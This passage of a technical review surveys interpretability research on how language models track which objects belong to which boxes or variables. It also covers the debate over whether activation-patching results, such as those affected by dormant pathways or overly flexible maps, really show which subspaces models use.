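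Δ_Q(i→j) = μ_Q(j) − μ_Q(i)

They computed Δ_K in the same way from the keys at the boxes and objects in the description, using 100 prompts with random words.

In the example, the query matches ID 1, which belongs to the lamp. Adding Δ_Q(1→0) to the query should make it match the kite instead. Swapping the IDs in the keys without changing the query should also direct attention to the kite, which now has ID 1. If both the query and the keys change, the query matches ID 0, which now belongs to the lamp, so attention should return to the lamp.

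The table shows the average change in log(attention to the other pair / attention to the original pair). A value of 2.66 means this ratio grew about 14-fold, and 0 means no change.

| Model | Random direction | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
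| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Only Gemma-2-9B clearly shows the predicted pattern. Editing its queries moved the logit difference between the two objects by 4.25 towards the other object, compared with 0.48 for a random direction. The combined edit still moved it by 1.57, so the two edits did not cancel completely. Even in this model, the query edit switched which pair received the most attention in only 47% of prompts.

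Changing the keys at box labels alone redirected attention but moved the logits by only 0.04, while changing the keys at objects moved them by 4.35. The labels seem to help the attention heads find a pair, but the objects matter more for the answer.

Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern very faintly. In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect or the wrong effect, and the combined change didn't restore the original attention. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry binding information mainly in the keys. This doesn't explain how the query matches the right key, though the query may use information that the average difference misses. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method would underestimate a signal that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

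### How far the two studies agree

Oh and Demberg present their result as consistent with that of Tang and colleagues. In both studies, the model looks up the object when the question arrives, and neither study finds a complete updated list of boxes. But the two studies share no models or prompts, and they use different operations. Tang and colleagues' finding that models process several operations in parallel has no counterpart in Oh and Demberg's circuit, because a single swap involves no ordering. Oh and Demberg did add a second, distracting swap and two more boxes, with consistent results, but they list texts with multiple swaps as future work. A real test would be a chain of swaps that all affect the answer, since the model would have to apply them from last to first.

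One of their tests is also weaker evidence for binding at retrieval than they suggest. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap. But the information for every answer has to pass through the colon, so a strong effect there is expected whether the model updates its record at the swap or settles the binding at retrieval. The result at the full stop is more informative, because that patch mainly affected the answer about one box, and patching a complete updated record should have affected others too.

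That patch did have some effect, though, and the remove tag also exists before any question. The model therefore does some processing as it reads an operation. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, asked how much it stores at the operation's tokens. Information about a swap sentence reaches later tokens only through the keys and values the model has stored for that sentence. Wu and Shomali left these stored vectors unchanged, hid the descriptions of the boxes and trained a small add-on that affected only how the model processed the question and answer.

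Three models named the right object at most 6% of the time without the add-on and 75% to 100% of the time with it. The swap sentence names no object, and the add-on couldn't change what the model had stored, so the model must already have stored enough information to recover the objects. Wu and Shomali leave open whether the add-on looks up the answer or computes it from other stored information.

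The unmodified model uses this information mainly to find where a value is given. In a version of the task with variables, researchers replaced the stored vectors for "a = b + 1" with those for "a = c + 1". The variables' values were the same in both programs. Llama-3.1-8B then answered with c's value plus one in 64% of cases, up from 0.8%. It never gave that answer when the line that sets c's value was also hidden, so it had been looking up c's value in the program rather than reading a stored result.

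These findings limit the claim that models compute states only when asked. Llama and Mistral store something about the objects in a swap as they read it, but they seldom use it to answer. The add-on could recover the values only of variables that an operation reads or writes, so this record is still far from a full, updated world state. Tang and colleagues may have missed such a record because their probes at the operations read only the last layer, while in Llama-3.1-8B the add-on got its information mainly from layers 12 to 15 of 32.

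### Old values that stay in the text

A model that doesn't overwrite old states has to select between old and current values each time it answers. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined dialogues in which a detail changes. Probes could read the old value at its original mention 87% to 90% of the time and the new value at its own mention 89% to 94%. But at the point where the model acts, probes did barely better than chance at identifying which value was current.

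Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that this choice often goes wrong. When they repeatedly gave a variable new values, Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the same variable. In a related test on dialogues, even when the model answered with an old value, a probe at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 85%. Attention at that position favoured old values more in wrong answers than in right ones.

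In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93% of errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came in between. A model can therefore register an update correctly and still answer with an old value later.

Long histories remain difficult even for stronger models, which can record intermediate states by reasoning in writing before they answer. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs in which 2,048 operations move items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other responses reached the length limit. When the prompt gave the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly.

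## Whether patching a subspace shows that the model uses it

When a subspace patch produces the predicted answer, researchers usually conclude that the model stores the relevant information in that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion doesn't always follow, because a patch can change the answer by activating an otherwise dormant pathway.

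### An effect through a dormant pathway

Let u and w be two perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose activations differ along u depending on whether a question is about the first box or the second, but nothing later in the model responds to u. Suppose also that moving an activation along w would change the answer, but the value along w is always 0 in ordinary runs. Patching either direction alone has no effect, because later layers don't respond to u and patching w replaces 0 with 0.

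Now patch along the diagonal between them, v = (u + w)/√2. If the source activation is u and the target activation is −u, they differ by 2u. The length of this difference along v is 2u · v = √2, so the patch adds

√2 · v = u + w

| Activation | Along u | Along w |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −1 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 |
| Target after the patch | 0 | 1 |

The value along w is now 1, although it is 0 in both original runs. Later layers do not use u, so the whole effect on the answer comes from w. Someone who saw only the answer would think the model stores the box number along v.

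Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. It multiplies its input by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then adds these up with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output always equals the input. An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

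### Tests in GPT-2

The feedforward layers of a transformer have many directions like u. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that carries this signal, once in the hidden values of a feedforward layer that earlier research had found to play little part in the task, and once in the residual stream just after that layer.

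The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Preference removed, feedforward layer | Answers changed | Preference removed, residual stream | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
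| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feedforward layer, removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the patch's effect, as the dormant-pathway account predicts. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer. In the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that three attention heads known to fetch the name can read. All three patches had similar effects there.

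They also replaced the feedforward layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the model's preference, and its effect was even stronger. That direction can't reflect anything the layer learned. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the facts the model recalled, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or patched the whole layer.

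Makelov and colleagues recommend these two checks, along with measuring how much ordinary activations vary along each part of the direction. They also advise searching in the residual stream, because every update at a token passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. Researchers should also identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. In GPT-2, the heads that produce the name-order signal wrote to the residual stream direction. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the attention of the heads that fetch the name.

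### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary inputs also make activations vary along directions that the next step ignores. A correct direction can therefore have a large component that the next step ignores, and so fail the first check.

Their example is the third hidden value in the tiny network, which carries the input to the output. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part alone changes the output by only 20% as much as patching along the full direction, giving 1.8 instead of 5.

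The 20% depends on a choice of scale, since (0, 0.4, 0.2) is only 0.45 long. Rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary subspace patch, it gives an output of 5 and passes the check, but then the misleading diagonal passes too. The network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so removing the ignored part from either direction leaves the same part, and the check can't distinguish them. In a feedforward layer with 768 outputs, the remaining parts could more easily differ.

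Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching changed 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that logits can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of one of two names falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the model's preference for that name is gone, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often carry the same signal, so three that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

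The factual recall test used a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that each direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also found the name-order signal in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching one direction there worked in 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the feedforward layer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

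Makelov and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues about what the feedforward direction represents. It could be one of two real signals that normally cancel each other out until the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it unlikely, because they expect to find such a direction in nearly every feedforward layer between the heads that send a signal and those that receive it. Wu and colleagues would regard any such pathway as a fact about the network worth discovering. For the binding studies, it matters more in practice how often a successful patch depends on such a direction.

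### Patches that leave the ordinary range

A patch can produce an unusual activation even without a dormant direction. Suppose ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several methods produce unusual activations, including Feng and Steinhardt's patches with average differences, which they replicated. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the original conclusions. A departure from ordinary activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

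In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested when this happens by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search readily found the pathways that drove individual neurons outside their usual range, and these accounted for 81% to 100% of its successful patches, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Measuring how far a patched activation was from ordinary ones did not reveal the problem, since on this task patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine patches were.

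In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the directions that normally carry the signal. About 30% of the successful patches on subject–verb agreement then looked suspicious. However, their test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore weak evidence that such pathways are rare. None of the tasks involved binding several entities to their attributes.

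### Maps that fit any algorithm

A second objection concerns the map researchers use to match activations to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. In distributed alignment search, this map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output.

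Roughly, if every input has its own activation, a complex enough map can convert each activation to whatever value the algorithm requires for that input. After a patch, it can return an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models. With a complex map, patches produced the predicted answer 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

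A linear map must use the same directions for every prompt, so it can't treat each input as a separate case. Limiting the map to a low-rank subspace restricts it further. These restrictions make a successful patch more informative, but using a linear map assumes that the model represents the variable along fixed directions. If the representation is curved, a linear search may miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

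Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. Their linear map sometimes gave the predicted answer more often than the network was right, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Linearity also doesn't answer Makelov and colleagues' objection, since v in the first example is a single straight direction. Testing on new words is a useful additional check, because the complex map no longer worked well when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

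### Why equally readable subspaces can differ in effect

Both objections concern patches that work. Some patches fail even though a probe can read the information from the same subspace. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. For a small step along a direction d, the change in the probability of an answer is approximately

σₚ(Jd) · σₚ(r) · corrₚ(r, Jd)

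The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the answer and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability p.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the step affects the model's output in general. The second, responsiveness, measures how easily the answer's probability can change in this context. For a single token, responsiveness is 0.5 when the token's probability is 50%, but only about 0.1 when the probability is 1%. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours the answer or other tokens.

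Suppose two directions encode a box's number equally well, and the responsiveness is 0.5 for both. If the first has a capacity of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.8, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the second has the same alignment but a capacity of 0.05, the product is 0.02. If the alignment were negative, a step in the same direction would make the answer less likely.

Shafran and Geva illustrate this with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and a direction for "green". Capacity was highest at the last token, but alignment was 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". A step at "green" therefore had an estimated effect on the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as large as a step at the last token.

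They then tested directions for 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 dimensions, about 1% of the residual stream's width, and these dimensions varied with the context. Restricting probes to high-capacity directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered the probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

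This could explain why a model can hold a readable trait on the next person's token without using it to answer a direct question. It doesn't resolve the dispute about dormant pathways, because capacity measures what would happen if an activation moved along a direction, not whether activations move that way in ordinary runs. The dormant direction w could therefore have high capacity.

### Safeguards in the binding studies

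Most of the binding studies patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. How they choose their directions also matters. Feng and Steinhardt, and also Zhou, used average differences, while Dai and colleagues used principal directions in 2024. Both kinds of direction come from variation in ordinary activations, so a direction that never varies, like w, contributes nothing to them. Distributed alignment search, which Steele, Wen and Han used, can still pick such a direction because it searches for whatever changes the answer.

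Several studies, including Feng and Steinhardt's and Zhou's, compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. This shows that the effect doesn't come from the size of the change alone. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions would almost certainly fail to activate a dormant pathway, so the misleading direction v would also pass this test.

Patching the whole activation as well is a stronger check. In the first example, the whole patch adds 2u and leaves the answer unchanged, which shows that v is misleading. Prakash and colleagues found that subspace and whole-activation patches had the same effect at the final token. This is good evidence against a dormant pathway, although the whole activation could still work through a different direction from the subspace.

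Li and Webb tested their vectors on new entities, as did Zhou. Such tests help detect a method that has only memorised particular words, as Sutter and colleagues' complex map apparently did. But Makelov and colleagues' feedforward direction still had its misleading effect when they tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

Some patches make the model give an answer that neither run gave, such as "beer" when the original answers were "coffee" and "tea". These patches can't just be copying the source's answer, which was the weakness Wu and colleagues identified in the factual recall test. This is strong evidence about what information the patch transfers, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the subspace, because a dormant pathway could also transfer an order number.

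Steele, Wen and Han also removed their routers from ordinary runs, and OLMo's accuracy fell almost to zero. This drop alone doesn't show that the model needs the subspace, because removing a subspace can also activate a dormant pathway. For example, removing v from the target activation −u leaves −0.5 along u and adds 0.5 along w. Ruling this out would require checking that the removed directions vary in ordinary runs and that later components read the part that varies.
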